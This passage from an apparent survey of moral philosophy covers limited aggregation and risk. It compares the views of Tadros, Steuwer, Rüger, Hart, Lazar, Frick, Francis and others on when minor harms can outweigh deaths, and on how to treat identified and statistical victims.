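Most later repairs drop the single cut-off. Victor Tadros proposed a local version, on which a claim can be irrelevant to one comparison within a choice and relevant to another. We first ask whether enough claims relevant to the strongest claim match it. If they don't, we satisfy the strongest claim; otherwise, we move to the next strongest. Van Gils, who developed a version of this as "sequential claims-matching", discusses how to match the claims and what to do with partial leftovers. For instance, when three blindings match a death, it isn't obvious whether the spare 20 points may help match another claim.

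Local matching handles the regulator's choice well. The two deaths match each other, ten broken arms are compared with one case of paralysis, and the arms outweigh the paralysis by 60 to 50, as before. But the person left to die can complain that ten broken arms decided which life the regulator saved. This was Tomlin's chief concern about Tadros's view. Whether we save a life, or hundreds of thousands of lives, could depend on one person's mild headache, much like the sore throat in Kamm's example.

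Steuwer tries to prevent this by giving people a veto. He also balances claims against each other, starting with the strongest, and lets one claim balance another only if the two are relevant to each other. But anyone with a strong claim can veto counting claims that are irrelevant to it, if counting them would mean that person isn't saved. In the regulator's choice, the person whom the second fault will kill can veto counting the broken arms, so the regulator must correct the second fault. The added deaths therefore do change her decision. Steuwer admits that such a switch may seem counterintuitive, but he thinks it has a rationale, because there is now somebody to whom she couldn't justify letting broken arms decide.

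The veto also means that, on his view, whether a mild claim counts can depend on which side it is on. Suppose that ten moderate impairments balance one severe one, and ten mild impairments balance one moderate one, but that mild impairments are irrelevant to severe ones. Suppose also that we can help either one person with a severe impairment and eleven with mild ones, or eleven people with moderate ones. The mild claims count, and they decide the case in favour of the person with the severe impairment. If the mild claims were on the other side, that person could veto them. Steuwer defends this by arguing that counting mild claims in someone's favour doesn't disrespect them. The people with moderate impairments might reply that they lost because of claims that wouldn't have counted on their own side.

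Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, proposes a simpler rule. If one person has a much stronger claim than anyone whose interests conflict with hers, we must satisfy it. Otherwise we should bring about the best outcome, which we may identify by adding up all the claims. With a death on each side, no one has a claim much stronger than every opposing claim, so the regulator adds them all and prevents the broken arms, by 160 to 150. The drawback is that trivial claims count again once there is a serious enough claim on the same side. As stated, the rule would apparently let one blinding and 200,001 lost hours (just over 100 in total) outweigh a death, although no number of lost hours could do so alone. Rüger describes his view as more modest than its rivals, and the exclusion of trivial claims in such cases seems to be part of what he gives up.

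### Horton's "Always Aggregate"

Horton argued in "Always Aggregate" (2018) that every limited view faces a fatal dilemma. Hart restates the dilemma with slightly different cases in "Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma" (2024). Assume that four lost limbs match one death, that four lost fingers match one case of paraplegia, and that lost fingers are too slight to count against a death. Five people about to lose a limb then take priority over one dying man, and 1,000 people about to lose a finger take priority over 100 facing paraplegia.

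Suppose a hospital has the dying man and 100 people facing paraplegia in one ward, and five people facing the loss of a limb and 1,000 facing the loss of a finger in another. The director can help only one ward, and she chooses the second. Now suppose the patients had arrived in stages. At first she had to choose between the dying man and the 1,000 people about to lose a finger, and she was going to save the man. Then the 100 people facing paraplegia joined his ward, and the five facing the loss of a limb joined the other. His ward gained more patients, with worse injuries, than the other ward did, yet she switched to helping the other ward. Hart agrees with Horton that no view with this result is acceptable, and says that the matching rule van Gils and Tomlin proposed in 2019 has it. He thinks Steuwer's view has a version of the same problem.

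If she helps the dying man's ward instead, she saves two groups that would each have lost if the choices were separate. This violates what Hart calls Weak Additivity: if A is preferable to B, and C to D, then A with C should be preferable to B with D. Horton illustrates how strange this is with two pairs of buttons, where each button saves one group. Someone whose arms are too short to reach both pairs at once would have to save the people losing limbs and then those losing fingers. If her arms were slightly longer, she could permissibly press two buttons together to save the dying man and the people facing paraplegia.

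Hart replies that no limited view can satisfy Weak Additivity anyway. If we compare the dying man with the people losing fingers, and the people facing paraplegia with those losing limbs, the man and the people facing paraplegia win both times. The same four groups therefore give opposite results depending on how we pair them. So a limited aggregationist should reject Weak Additivity and choose a view that at least doesn't abandon the ward whose case has become stronger. Hart says we already know that values don't always add up, since a bookend is worth more with its partner, and a football team can beat another whose players are all individually better.

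Those examples show that the principle can fail, but not why it fails here. Hart explains this with a rule he calls Match by Closeness, under which we compare each claim with the relevant claims nearest to it in strength. Once the wards are full, we can match the lost limbs with paraplegia instead of with a death. That leaves the death unmatched, and the lost fingers can't count against it. Hart thinks this is also easier to justify to the patients, because it is better to tell someone that we are busy saving people from a similar injury than from a much milder one.

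He points out that the two button choices in Horton's story are independent, so we should treat them separately regardless of how long anyone's arms are. In the hospital, however, helping one group means helping everyone else in the ward. This explains why arm length doesn't matter, but full aggregationists will still find it hard to accept that the hospital can change which patients the director ought to help merely by changing which of them share a ward. That may be tolerable for someone who already thinks that the strength of a claim depends on what it competes with.

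Defenders of limited aggregation are still looking for better versions of it. *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim, 2024) proposes a threshold approach to answer the charge that limited aggregation violates principles of rational choice. Full aggregation doesn't need such rules, but it implies that enough lost hours outweigh a life.

### When the money can be divided

Tomlin raises a further problem about health care that applies equally to a regulator with a budget. Suppose a hospital has $1 million. Two patients need life-saving operations at $500,000 each, and a billion people need a headache pill at a tenth of a cent each. The hospital could pay for one operation and half a billion pills, and it could satisfy any two individuals' claims together. Voorhoeve's rule as written therefore gives no answer, because none of the claims compete on his definition, even though the dying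 seem to be competing with the people who have headaches.

The obvious amendment, comparing every claim with the strongest claim on the same resources, lets a claim exclude others even after it has been met. Suppose the regulator's staff need only one day to correct a fault that would kill a patient. They can spend the rest of the month on either one difficult fault that would blind three people or a hundred easy ones that would each break somebody's arm. Under the amendment, the patient's claim still rules out the broken arms, so the staff must work on the difficult fault, although the patient is already safe and the broken arms would otherwise outweigh the blindness by 600 to 120.

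It seems more sensible to settle the strongest claim first and then start again with whatever money or time is left. Tomlin tests this with another $1 million budget. One patient needs a $500,000 life-saving treatment, forty people with severe impairments need $25,000 each, and 10,000 people with mild ones need $100 each. Ten severe impairments outweigh a death, and ten mild ones outweigh a severe one. The hospital first spends $500,000 on twenty people with severe impairments instead of on the dying patient. It then sets her claim aside and spends the other $500,000 on 5,000 people with mild impairments, whose claims were supposed to be irrelevant to hers. Tomlin is unsure whether this wrongs her. She lost to twenty people whose claims count against hers, but the hospital could still have paid for her treatment with the second $500,000.

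## How should a risk of harm be counted?

Voorhoeve's rule and its rivals assume that we know what will happen to each person if we don't help, but a regulator rarely knows that. A faulty dosing system gives every patient some chance of an overdose, though most will not get one. It would be hard to live by a rule that treated any chance of death like a certain death. As Lazar points out, someone who drives to the store for popcorn and chocolate might kill a pedestrian on the way, and we still think the trip is permissible.

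Lazar shows that we can't solve this problem in the obvious way, by applying limited aggregation to each possible outcome and then averaging the results, weighted by probability. Suppose we can either spare Xavier a 99 per cent risk of death or spare a billion people a 10 per cent risk of a headache, and that either all of them will have the headache or none will. Saving Xavier scores 1,000,000 and curing a headache scores 1, except that headaches score nothing in any outcome where Xavier's life is at stake. There is still one chance in a thousand that Xavier is healthy and everyone else has a headache, and in that outcome curing the headaches scores a billion. On average, treating the headaches scores 1,000,000 and treating Xavier scores 990,000. (The manuscript prints 999,000, apparently by mistake.) Unless Xavier's death is completely certain, enough headaches will outweigh it. Since almost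 nothing is completely certain, limited aggregation almost never applies when the scores are averaged in this way.

Critics of adding up harms therefore need to explain what claim a person has when the harm may never happen. There are two main accounts, and people who agree about Transmitter Room have disagreed about which to accept.

### A vaccine for 100 million children

Suppose we could vaccinate 100 million children against a serious but non-fatal disease. The vaccine gives each child an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. The disease is bad enough that the vaccine is worth the risk for each child, but we should expect about 100 to die, and the chance that they all survive is negligible.

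On the *ex ante view*, the strength of a person's claim depends on their expected loss before anyone knows the outcome. Every child can expect to gain on balance from the vaccine, so no child has a claim against it, and we should give it. On the *ex post view*, claims depend on the harms that people will suffer in the possible outcomes, whoever those people turn out to be. The vaccine will almost certainly kill some child, and a claim against dying is much stronger than one against a non-fatal illness. Someone who takes this view must therefore withhold the vaccine if they refuse to add claims across people, or if they are a limited aggregationist who thinks the illness is too mild to count against a death.

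The philosopher Johann Frick, who has developed the ex ante view in most detail, defends the vaccine with what he calls the Argument from the Single Person Case, which Steuwer sets out as follows. If there were only one child, we would vaccinate her, since it is in her interest and affects nobody else. If there were a second child in the same position, the two wouldn't compete for anything, so we should vaccinate both. The same reasoning applies to a third child and to the hundred-millionth. An ex post theorist has to say that the programme becomes wrong once it is large enough, even though each child's prospects are the same as if she were the only patient.

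The best reply on behalf of the children who will die is that the vaccine only seemed to be in their interests because nobody knew enough. A guardian who knew everything about the children would refuse the vaccine for any child it was going to kill. We don't know which children those are, but there will almost certainly be some, and Francis allows that their actual interests might reasonably matter more than how things looked beforehand. This reply has some force, but the same guardian would vaccinate all the other children, and we can't vaccinate only those children because we don't know who they are.

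Ex ante theories also risk permitting too much. A programme of dangerous medical experiments could improve everyone's prospects if researchers chose their subjects by lot and everyone else benefited from the cures. Frick rules this out with a Decomposition Test, which requires each step of a plan to be justifiable to everyone at the time someone takes it. The experiments fail because, after the draw, the researchers would have to justify severe hardship to particular people who no longer stand to gain, whereas the vaccine programme has no such step.

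The ex post view has trouble with large numbers of small risks. Steuwer imagines a pollutant that will make every Californian lose a little finger, and a chemical that would neutralise it but give each of them an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death. Across the state, there is a 63 per cent chance that somebody dies. In Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents, the chance is slightly over 1 per cent. An ex post theorist might therefore allow each county to release the chemical but forbid the state to do so. Yet each resident faces the same risk in both cases, so it is hard to say whom the state would wrong by releasing it.

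Lazar raises a similar problem about choices people make one at a time. Painkillers occasionally cause side effects that could make a driver lose control, and if enough drivers take them for headaches, one will eventually kill someone. An ex post theorist could reply that a long series of acts is permissible if each act is, even though a single act with the same total risk would be wrong. Lazar finds this reply strained but doesn't rule it out. Rüger discusses a version of Frick's vaccine case with one million children but still concludes that contractualists should adopt an amended ex post approach.

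### Three lotteries

Francis doesn't think the vaccine case refutes the ex post view, because the view's defenders could make an exception for gambles that benefit everyone. He objects instead that the view fails to respect the separateness of persons, a problem this exception wouldn't solve. To argue for this, he describes three lotteries, each with 100 million tickets and one winning number. Whoever holds that number is killed. In each lottery, we can either stop the draw or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger.

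| Lottery | Who holds the tickets | Chance that somebody dies | Greatest risk to any one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 99 million people, one each | 99% | 1 in 100 million |
| Unfair | Ted, who has 99 million | 99% | 99% |
| Single-Person | Bill, who has one | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |

An ex post theorist goes by the third column and treats the Fair and Unfair lotteries alike, giving the broken fingers no weight in either. On this view, it would be wrong to let Ted face almost certain death to prevent broken fingers, so it must also be wrong to let the Fair Lottery go ahead.

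A broken finger does count against one person's tiny risk of death in the Single-Person Lottery. If it didn't, we could hardly justify driving someone with a broken finger to hospital, since the drive puts pedestrians at a tiny risk of death. Bill faces the same risk in the Fair Lottery, which differs only in that 98,999,999 other people also have tickets. If no single ticket holder's claim is strong enough to exclude a broken finger from consideration, it is puzzling how a large number of them could, unless we are adding the claims together at the stage where limited aggregationists say we must compare people one by one.

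This argument rests on what Francis calls the Individualist Restriction on Claims. Under this restriction, whether a person's claim counts, and how strong it is, can't depend on how many equally strong claims oppose it, as long as there is at least one. Nor can it depend on whether helping that person would also help others. This is weaker than Scanlon's restriction because it allows us to add up the relevant claims afterwards. It is even compatible with utilitarianism, since a utilitarian can say that every claim counts in proportion to the expected loss.

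Francis accepts that an ex post theorist can reject the principle without contradiction. But he thinks they would then need another reason for refusing to let headaches outweigh a life, because the usual reason is that no one person suffers all the headaches. Lazar may have such a reason in our duties of rescue, where the numbers seem to matter from the start. Suppose terrorists are about to attack a subway station and an airport lounge, and each attack will kill 100 people on average. The subway attack exposes more people, at a lower risk to each. If I could prevent either attack by risking my own life, it doesn't seem that I would have to accept a greater risk for the people in the airport. What matters is the expected number of deaths, which we get by adding up each person's risk.

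### A claim for whoever will be harmed

Michael Otsuka tries to keep the ex post verdict in cases like the Fair Lottery without attributing the claim to a group. In a case of his that Steuwer calls Dust, the government has to release a hazard over either Florida or California. If it chooses Florida, a man named Bob Johnson will lose his leg. If it chooses California, exactly one of forty million people will die, the one with a certain genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who that is. If we discount claims by each resident's risk, each Californian has only a trivial claim against Bob's serious one, so the government should save Bob's leg and let a Californian die. Otsuka replies that an actual person would die in California, and that this person's claim is as strong as any claim against certain death.

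In Otsuka's next case, Wheel, a giant roulette wheel, rather than a genetic predisposition, determines who the victim is, and nothing settles this beforehand. Otsuka thinks we should still release the hazard over Florida.

Francis objects that the strong claim has to belong to someone. Suppose Bill's ticket would come up in the Fair Lottery, so the claim is his. If he holds the same ticket in the Single-Person Lottery, it will come up there too. We could say that he also has a strong claim in that case, but only if his number is going to come up, which doesn't help anyone who has to decide before the draw. Or we could say that his claim is strong only when other people have tickets, which breaks the Individualist Restriction. The same argument applies to every other ticket holder, and no ticket holder has a 99 per cent risk of dying.

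One could answer that somebody definitely has a strong claim, although it is indefinite who. Francis replies that each ticket holder, taken alone, definitely lacks a strong claim, and that under his restriction this remains true when the other ticket holders are included. So the answer fails if we accept his restriction, but an ex post theorist already has a reason to reject it.

Steuwer agrees with Otsuka about Dust but not about Wheel. His view, objective ex ante contractualism, considers the real chance of harm that a definite person faces, even if nobody can name that person. In Dust, "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" refers to the same person whatever the government does, so there is already someone for whom the dust means certain death. In Wheel, "the Californian whom the ball will hit" could turn out to be anyone in California. The victim in Wheel is therefore unlucky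 rather than doomed, and we can tell her that she had an excellent chance of escaping. Voorhoeve's test also counts against the victim in Wheel, since she would not have been permitted to avoid a one-in-forty-million risk at the cost of Bob's leg.

Steuwer supports the distinction with a story from the Second World War, although the writer who told it couldn't vouch for its truth. Pilots at an Allied air base had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. If half of them, chosen by lot, had flown one-way missions with heavier bomb loads and too little fuel to return, the other half could have stayed behind and lived. This plan would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival before the draw, but the base rejected it. He thinks the best explanation for the rejection is a special objection to dooming people.

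On this distinction, the vaccine programme is permissible if the deaths come from random mutations, but if they come from an undetectable genetic allergy, some children are already certain to die if vaccinated and have strong claims against it. This is odd because the parents would have the same information and odds in both cases. Steuwer accepts that the mechanism matters, but Frick disagrees and thinks that when we can't identify the victim, or could do so only at excessive cost, we should treat the case as one of many small risks.

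Steuwer and Francis disagree about how to describe people when assigning them claims. Steuwer imagines a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease x and the other disease y, but the doctor doesn't know which has which. If she thinks of them by name, their prospects are the same and she can choose whatever is best for both. If she thinks of them as the patient with x and the patient with y, she can see that whatever she does will help one at the other's expense. Steuwer prefers the second description. Francis would describe people so that each person's claim matches the risk they believe they face, at least when everyone has the same information. On that approach, the victim in Dust has a claim based on only a one-in-forty-million risk, since she doesn't know about her gene either.

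### When everyone shares the same fate

The ex post view becomes harder to state when it isn't certain that anyone will be harmed. In Guns, another case from Otsuka's sequence, forty million guns each point at a different Californian, and each has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one person dies, a 26 per cent chance that at least two die and an 8 per cent chance that at least three do.

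Steuwer suggests, on the ex post theorist's behalf, that we rank the people in each possible outcome from worst-off to best-off. "The worst-off Californian" then has a 63 per cent risk of death, although that may be a different person in each outcome. The second worst-off has a 26 per cent risk, and so on. This gives the ex post theorist a set of claims to compare, though each belongs to a position in the ranking rather than to a particular person.

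He then adds his own case, Gas, in which there is a one-in-forty-million chance that all forty million Californians die and otherwise nobody is hurt. This is a *correlated risk*, which harms either everyone exposed or no one. The expected number of deaths is one, as in Guns and Wheel. But the worst-off Californian, like everyone else in the ranking, now has only a one-in-forty-million risk of death. An ex post theorist who discounts these claims is left with forty million trivial ones, much like those of the disappointed viewers in Transmitter Room. If she adds them up, she needs to explain why she won't add up the viewers' losses. If she doesn't, she must give less protection against a risk that everyone shares than against an equal expected loss that is sure to fall on one person.

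Rüger's ex post rule takes the second course. It permits a choice when the expected strongest complaint against it is no stronger than the expected strongest complaint against the alternative. If we apply the rule to these cases, we can infer that the expected strongest complaint is one full death in Wheel, 63 per cent of a death in Guns and one forty-millionth of a death in Gas. The rule counts only the worst-off position in each outcome, so it makes no difference whether one person or everyone dies in that position. That may be acceptable to someone who already refuses to add up harms across people, but it is a surprising result for a view that was attractive because it gave serious weight to unknown victims.

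### Discounting before or after the relevance test

A limited aggregationist can discount a claim for the harm's improbability either before or after deciding whether the claim counts, and the order can reverse the verdict. Suppose a death still has the invented score of 100, the cut-off is still one tenth, and a headache scores 0.001.

Suppose one person faces a one-in-a-billion risk of death, and a million other people will each have a headache unless we leave that person at risk. If we apply the relevance test before discounting for probability, we compare a headache with a death. The headaches then don't count, and we must protect the one person from a minute risk, however many headaches this causes. Lazar considers a similar case and finds it very strange to deny that anyone facing a headache has a claim. If we discount first, the risk of death becomes so small a claim that the headaches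 easily count, and we prevent them.

Suppose Xavier faces a one-in-two risk of death, while ten million others each face a one-in-a-million risk. If we discount each harm by its probability before applying the relevance test, Xavier's claim scores 50 and each of the others scores 0.0001, so theirs don't count. We then save Xavier, which prevents half a death on average and allows ten. Adding more people to the larger group would make no difference, which Lazar calls "obviously wrong". If we apply the relevance test first, we compare death with death, so everyone's claim counts and the larger group wins by 1,000 to 50.

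Neither order works well in both cases. In the headache case, it is a mistake to let an unlikely death exclude other claims without first discounting it for its improbability. In Xavier's case, it is a mistake to exclude a death because it is unlikely. A theory could avoid both mistakes by discounting a claim when it is used to exclude others, but not when others are used to exclude it.

Lazar builds something like this into a hybrid of the ex ante and ex post views. He wants a rule that lets small risks of death add up against a larger risk of death. Headaches should never add up to outweigh one person's high risk of death, but they should be able to outweigh one person's very low risk of death, even when we repeat the choice so often that somebody is almost sure to die.

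His rule gives a person a claim against an expected loss unless the harms on the other side outweigh that loss by too much. To total those harms, we leave out any that would be too slight even if it were certain, then weight the rest by their probabilities. The claims on one side are overridden if the relevant harms on the other side outweigh them, even slightly. If no claims remain, we do whatever is best in expectation, giving the worse off any extra weight we think they should have.

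Xavier has a claim because nobody has to accept a one-in-two risk of death to prevent ten expected deaths. But ten expected deaths outweigh his half an expected death, so we save the larger group despite his claim. If Xavier's risk of death were nine in ten and the others faced only headaches, no number of headaches could outweigh his claim.

Lazar acknowledges a drawback of the rule. Suppose one unknown person among a billion will certainly die unless we allow a great many headaches. Under the rule, no individual in the billion has a claim, so we may prevent the headaches and let that person die if there are enough headaches. He advises readers who can't accept this to adopt an ex post view and look for an explanation of why we may still drive to the store.

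### A hundred Texans and eight million New Yorkers

Francis tests the competing views with a case called Deaths vs Risks of Death. A hundred Texans face certain death, and there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. We know everyone's name. We can either save the Texans or eliminate the risk to the New Yorkers. Eliminating the risk saves 800 people on average, so a full aggregationist will choose it.

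The standard ex ante view favours the Texans, because each New Yorker's claim is only one ten-thousandth as strong as a claim against certain death. Many ex post theorists agree, since it is very unlikely that any New Yorker will die. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues more generally that, on both views, efforts to reduce catastrophic risk typically generate very weak claims.

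Francis thinks we should save the New Yorkers. He starts from a different case, in which a lottery will pick 800 New Yorkers to die and we can either save them or save one Californian whom we can name. An ex ante theorist seems committed to saving the Californian, a conclusion Francis regards as clearly false. If we should save the 800, then each New Yorker's one-in-ten-thousand risk must count against a certain death. The Individualist Restriction implies that this risk must still count if only one New Yorker faces it, and also if all eight million will live or die together. That last case has the same structure as Deaths vs Risks of Death.

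But if a small risk of death is strong enough to count against a certain death, it may also seem strong enough to exclude a broken finger from consideration. We would then have to protect Bill from his single lottery ticket. Francis answers that we have been using "strength" to mean three different things.

- *Aggregative strength* is how much a claim adds to the total once we have decided to count it.
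- *Relevance-retaining strength* is how well a claim resists exclusion by stronger claims.
- *Irrelevance-making strength* is how well a claim excludes weaker ones.

When every harm is certain, a single score can serve all three purposes. Francis separates these purposes when there is risk, and amends Voorhoeve's four steps to match.

1. A person has a claim against a risk of harm. Its aggregative and irrelevance-making strengths depend on the person's expected loss, but its relevance-retaining strength depends on the worst harm that the person might suffer.
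2. Claims compete under the same condition as before.
3. A claim is relevant if its relevance-retaining strength is great enough beside the irrelevance-making strength of the competing claim that has the most of it.
4. We should choose the option that satisfies the largest total of relevant claims, measured by aggregative strength.

On the same scores, each Texan's claim can exclude any claim with a relevance-retaining strength below 10. Each New Yorker might die, so her claim has a relevance-retaining strength of 100 and counts. It adds only 0.01 to the total, but the eight million such claims together outweigh the Texans' claims by 80,000 to 10,000.

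The rule also settles the lottery cases. Suppose a broken finger scores 1. Ted's 99 per cent risk can exclude anything below 9.9, so we save Ted. Bill's risk is worth 0.000001, which is too little to exclude a broken finger, so we prevent the broken fingers. In the Fair Lottery each ticket holder is in Bill's position, and their claims total 99, against 99 million for the broken fingers. We should therefore prevent the broken fingers and let the lottery go ahead, although it will almost certainly kill someone.

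Many people will find that last verdict hard to accept, and Francis gives a version that sounds worse. One Californian, chosen at random, will die unless we let everyone in Texas have a migraine. If there are enough Texans, under his rule we should prevent the migraines and let the Californian die. Joe Horton argues that it would be bizarre to let an unknown person die to prevent enough trivial harms, yet refuse to let a known person die to prevent any number of them.

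Francis replies that we seem to make such trades already. Air pollution killed around 3.3 million people in 2015 on one estimate, and in-flight entertainment systems account for roughly 0.003 to 0.01 per cent of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to spending, making these systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year. Francis admits the true figure could be very different, but thinks it extremely plausible that at least one person has died. Few of us conclude that airlines must remove the screens. We would be more inclined to think so if the factories leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy. This suggests that people react differently to the two kinds of death, though part of the reason may be that they have never thought about the pollution.

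Steuwer raises a different difficulty for anyone who counts tiny risks of death against certain death. Suppose we can save only one of two strangers, and saving the first would mean calling an ambulance, which has a minute chance of killing a pedestrian. If the pedestrian's risk counts, it breaks the tie, and we would be required to save the second stranger. Steuwer finds this as objectionable as letting a sore throat decide who lives. Francis's rule appears to have this result, since the pedestrian might die and so has a claim that counts. Francis could reply that a risk of death, unlike a sore throat, is not disrespectful to mention to someone who is dying. That seems right when eight million people share the risk, but less convincing when one pedestrian bears a risk no greater than those we ignore whenever we drive.

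The table shows what each view counts as a person's claim. The verdicts for Steuwer, Rüger and Lazar are inferred from their rules, and Francis says only that Otsuka might favour the New Yorkers.

| View | What counts as a person's claim | Texans or New Yorkers? |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante (Frick) | The person's own expected loss, given what we know | Texans |
| Objective ex ante (Steuwer) | The person's own expected loss, given the real chances, even if we can't tell who the person is | Texans |
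| Ex post (Otsuka) | The full harm to whoever will suffer it | Possibly New Yorkers |
| Ex post (Rüger) | The harm to whoever has the strongest complaint in each outcome, weighted by the outcome's probability | Texans |
| Hybrid (Lazar) | The person's own expected loss, unless relevant harms to others outweigh it by too much | New Yorkers |
| Combined (Francis) | The person's own expected loss, which counts if the worst harm he or she might suffer is serious enough | New Yorkers |

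## Do known victims come before unknown ones?

An *identified victim* is a particular person who we know, before we decide, faces a grave harm. A *statistical victim* will also suffer such a harm, but nobody can tell beforehand which of the people at risk it will be. Full aggregation treats the two alike. Ex ante views, which are based on each person's own expected loss, usually put the identified victim first. Francis thinks they take this priority much too far.

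### Ted and the 800

Francis argues from the lottery case mentioned earlier, which he calls Identified vs Statistical Lives. We can save either Ted, a Californian who will otherwise die, or the 800 people the lottery will pick at random from eight million New Yorkers.

Suppose again that a death scores 100 and the cut-off is one tenth, so a claim needs a score of at least 10 to count against Ted's. Each New Yorker has a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death, so each of their claims scores 0.01. None of the eight million claims counts, so an ex ante theorist who accepts limited aggregation saves Ted. If the claims did count, they would total 80,000, compared with 100 for Ted's.

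On this view, the size of the pool can matter more than the number of deaths. If the lottery picked its 800 victims from only 8,000 people, each would face a one-in-ten risk and have a claim worth 10, which just meets the cut-off, so we would save the 800. If the pool had one more person, every claim would fall below the cut-off, and we would save Ted and let 800 people die.

Francis has a more outlandish version, in which a lottery will kill one trillion out of a quintillion Andromedans, who have the same moral status as humans. We can save either the trillion or Ted's left hand. Each Andromedan's risk of death is one in a million, presumably too small to count against the certain loss of a hand, so by the same reasoning we should save the hand. Francis accepts that it may matter somewhat that Ted is certain to be harmed while everyone in the lottery has excellent odds, but he denies that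 it can matter enough to justify results like these.

### Frick's other reasons

Frick doesn't want to abandon the 800 either. Francis reports that, for Frick, the ex ante view describes only one part of morality. People's individual complaints give us "reasons of equity", which generally favour Ted. But we also have reasons to make people better off, whoever they turn out to be, and these can favour the New Yorkers strongly enough to outweigh the reasons of equity.

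Francis asks how to add up this second kind of reason. If we add without limit, enough headaches will outweigh a death, which is what critics of aggregation wanted to avoid. If we add only when the harms on both sides are serious, we need a rule for doing so under risk. But a rule that gave the right answers in all these cases would already be an adequate theory of limited aggregation, and Francis doesn't see what the reasons of equity would add to it.

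Whether a victim is known might still matter in closer cases. Someone could think that we should save one known person rather than two unknown ones, but not rather than 800, and Francis grants that a view like his could give known victims some limited priority. He leaves this out of his own rule mainly for simplicity. A pluralist who includes it has to say roughly how many unknown deaths outweigh a known one, and it is hard to see what such a figure would be based on.

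### Ten deaths or one leg

Steuwer is more willing to accept the ex ante verdict. He changes Wheel, the case in which we must either let Bob Johnson lose a leg or let a giant roulette wheel kill a random Californian, so that the wheel drops ten balls and kills ten people. Each of the forty million Californians now faces a one-in-four-million risk. Steuwer thinks we may still save Bob's leg, because none of them has a complaint as strong as his. Each of them would have had to call an ambulance for Bob even if the ambulance had a one-in-four-million chance of skidding and killing the caller.

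Steuwer supports this by comparing it with a vaccine that carries the same risk and would spare every Californian a two-month limp. We should expect ten deaths, yet giving the vaccine seems permissible. If we also prefer saving ten lives to saving Bob's leg, and saving his leg to preventing any number of temporary limps, our preferences go in a circle. Steuwer avoids the circle by denying that we have to save the ten. Steuwer also thinks the vaccine would be permissible even if a small, unidentifiable part of the population were immune to it and so gained nothing, which is a reply to the possible objection that the vaccine is different because everyone at risk stands to gain from it. Francis isn't much troubled by the circle, since limited aggregation leads to circles anyway.

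Steuwer and Francis also disagree about how to describe the choice. Steuwer says that anyone who calls it "ten lives against a leg" has already assumed the ex post view, and that the choice is between one man's leg and a slight reduction in many people's risks. Francis replies that both descriptions are accurate. If we save Ted, millions of people face a small risk, and 800 people die. It doesn't beg the question to think that those deaths matter.

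Steuwer's acceptance has a limit, because he thinks that enough statistical victims could override an identified person's complaint, just as most philosophers who believe in rights think that we may violate them to prevent a catastrophe. He doesn't say how many would be enough, so it is unclear whether he would leave the 800 to die. Like Frick, he can justify saving them only by appealing to something beyond the complaints that individuals can make.

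Steuwer's theory gives weight to whether it is already settled who the victim will be, not to whether the victim has a name. He discusses a case of Caspar Hare's in which a rescuer can go north and save one person for certain, or go south, where a coin toss will decide which of two people she saves. If she goes north, each of the two southerners loses a 50 per cent chance of survival. Those losses are serious enough to count, and together they match the northerner's loss. The southerners can also object that going north distributes the chances less equally. Steuwer concludes that she should go south and save the statistical victim.

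### A revolver and a box

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, finds a reason to favour identified victims within the ex post view, which usually gives them no special priority. Suppose you must either point a revolver with one round in its six chambers at somebody and pull the trigger once, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Either way, the chance that you kill someone is one in six.

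Zameska argues that you should destroy the box. Contractualism requires us to justify our actions to actual people, and the person in front of the revolver certainly exists. If the box is full, you could justify either choice, because each potential victim has an equally strong objection. If the box is empty and you fire the revolver, you have put someone at risk for nobody's benefit. Destroying the box is therefore the only choice you can be sure you could justify.

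This won't help Ted, because the New York lottery is certain to kill 800 real people, so we can't dismiss their position on the grounds that it may turn out to have no one in it. Zameska's argument applies better to hazards that may never have a victim. Even there, accepting it means caring more about the risk of acting unjustifiably than about the risk of killing someone. A person who cares mostly about the killing will see that both options carry an equal chance of it and may well want to flip a coin.

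### Trivial harms and unknown deaths

Joe Horton's objection concerns deaths and trivial harms, whereas the objections so far concern deaths on both sides. He thinks it bizarre to let enough migraines outweigh an unknown person's death but not a known person's. He also argues that a theory that lets the unknown person die hasn't captured the conviction that lives come before headaches, which was the reason for limiting aggregation. In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020), Horton concludes that no limited view is adequate and that we should accept full aggregation.

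Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, finds a similar conflict between two plausible beliefs. We think it is wrong to cure many people's headaches rather than save a life, but that it isn't wrong to expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure their headache. If we impose this risk often enough, as with Lazar's painkillers, somebody will probably die, although no single dose seemed wrong.

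Francis replies that the difference matters morally. A particular person who is certain to die without help has a powerful complaint about being abandoned, whereas no Californian has such a complaint when the victim could be anyone in the state. He adds that the conviction we started with was about identified victims, so a theory can respect it without extending it to unidentified ones. This is fair up to a point, since Jones in the transmitter room and the man on the track in Late Train are both identified, and we can't infer from our reactions to them what we would think about an unknown victim.

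But learning who the victim is can then change what we ought to do, even when we already knew there would be one. Suppose a sealed envelope contains the name of the Californian who will die. Under Francis's rule, an official who hasn't opened it should prevent the migraines if there are enough of them. Once she has opened it and everyone knows the name, she should save the person instead. She knows beforehand that this will be so whatever the name is, so it is odd that she should act differently while the envelope stays shut. Steuwer avoids this result because the person named is already doomed, whether or not anyone has read the name. He faces a version of the problem only if nothing has yet settled who will die.

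### Speed limits and seat-back screens

We can test these judgments against our views on speed limits. In the 1998 article mentioned earlier, Alastair Norcross points out that a lower national speed limit would save many lives. It would also inconvenience a great many drivers, and few of us think we are obliged to accept that inconvenience. Norcross concludes from this that we already let small benefits to many people outweigh deaths, and that refusing to do so is less intuitive than it first appears. Someone who finds higher speed limits acceptable but would always save the man in Late Train needs to explain the difference.

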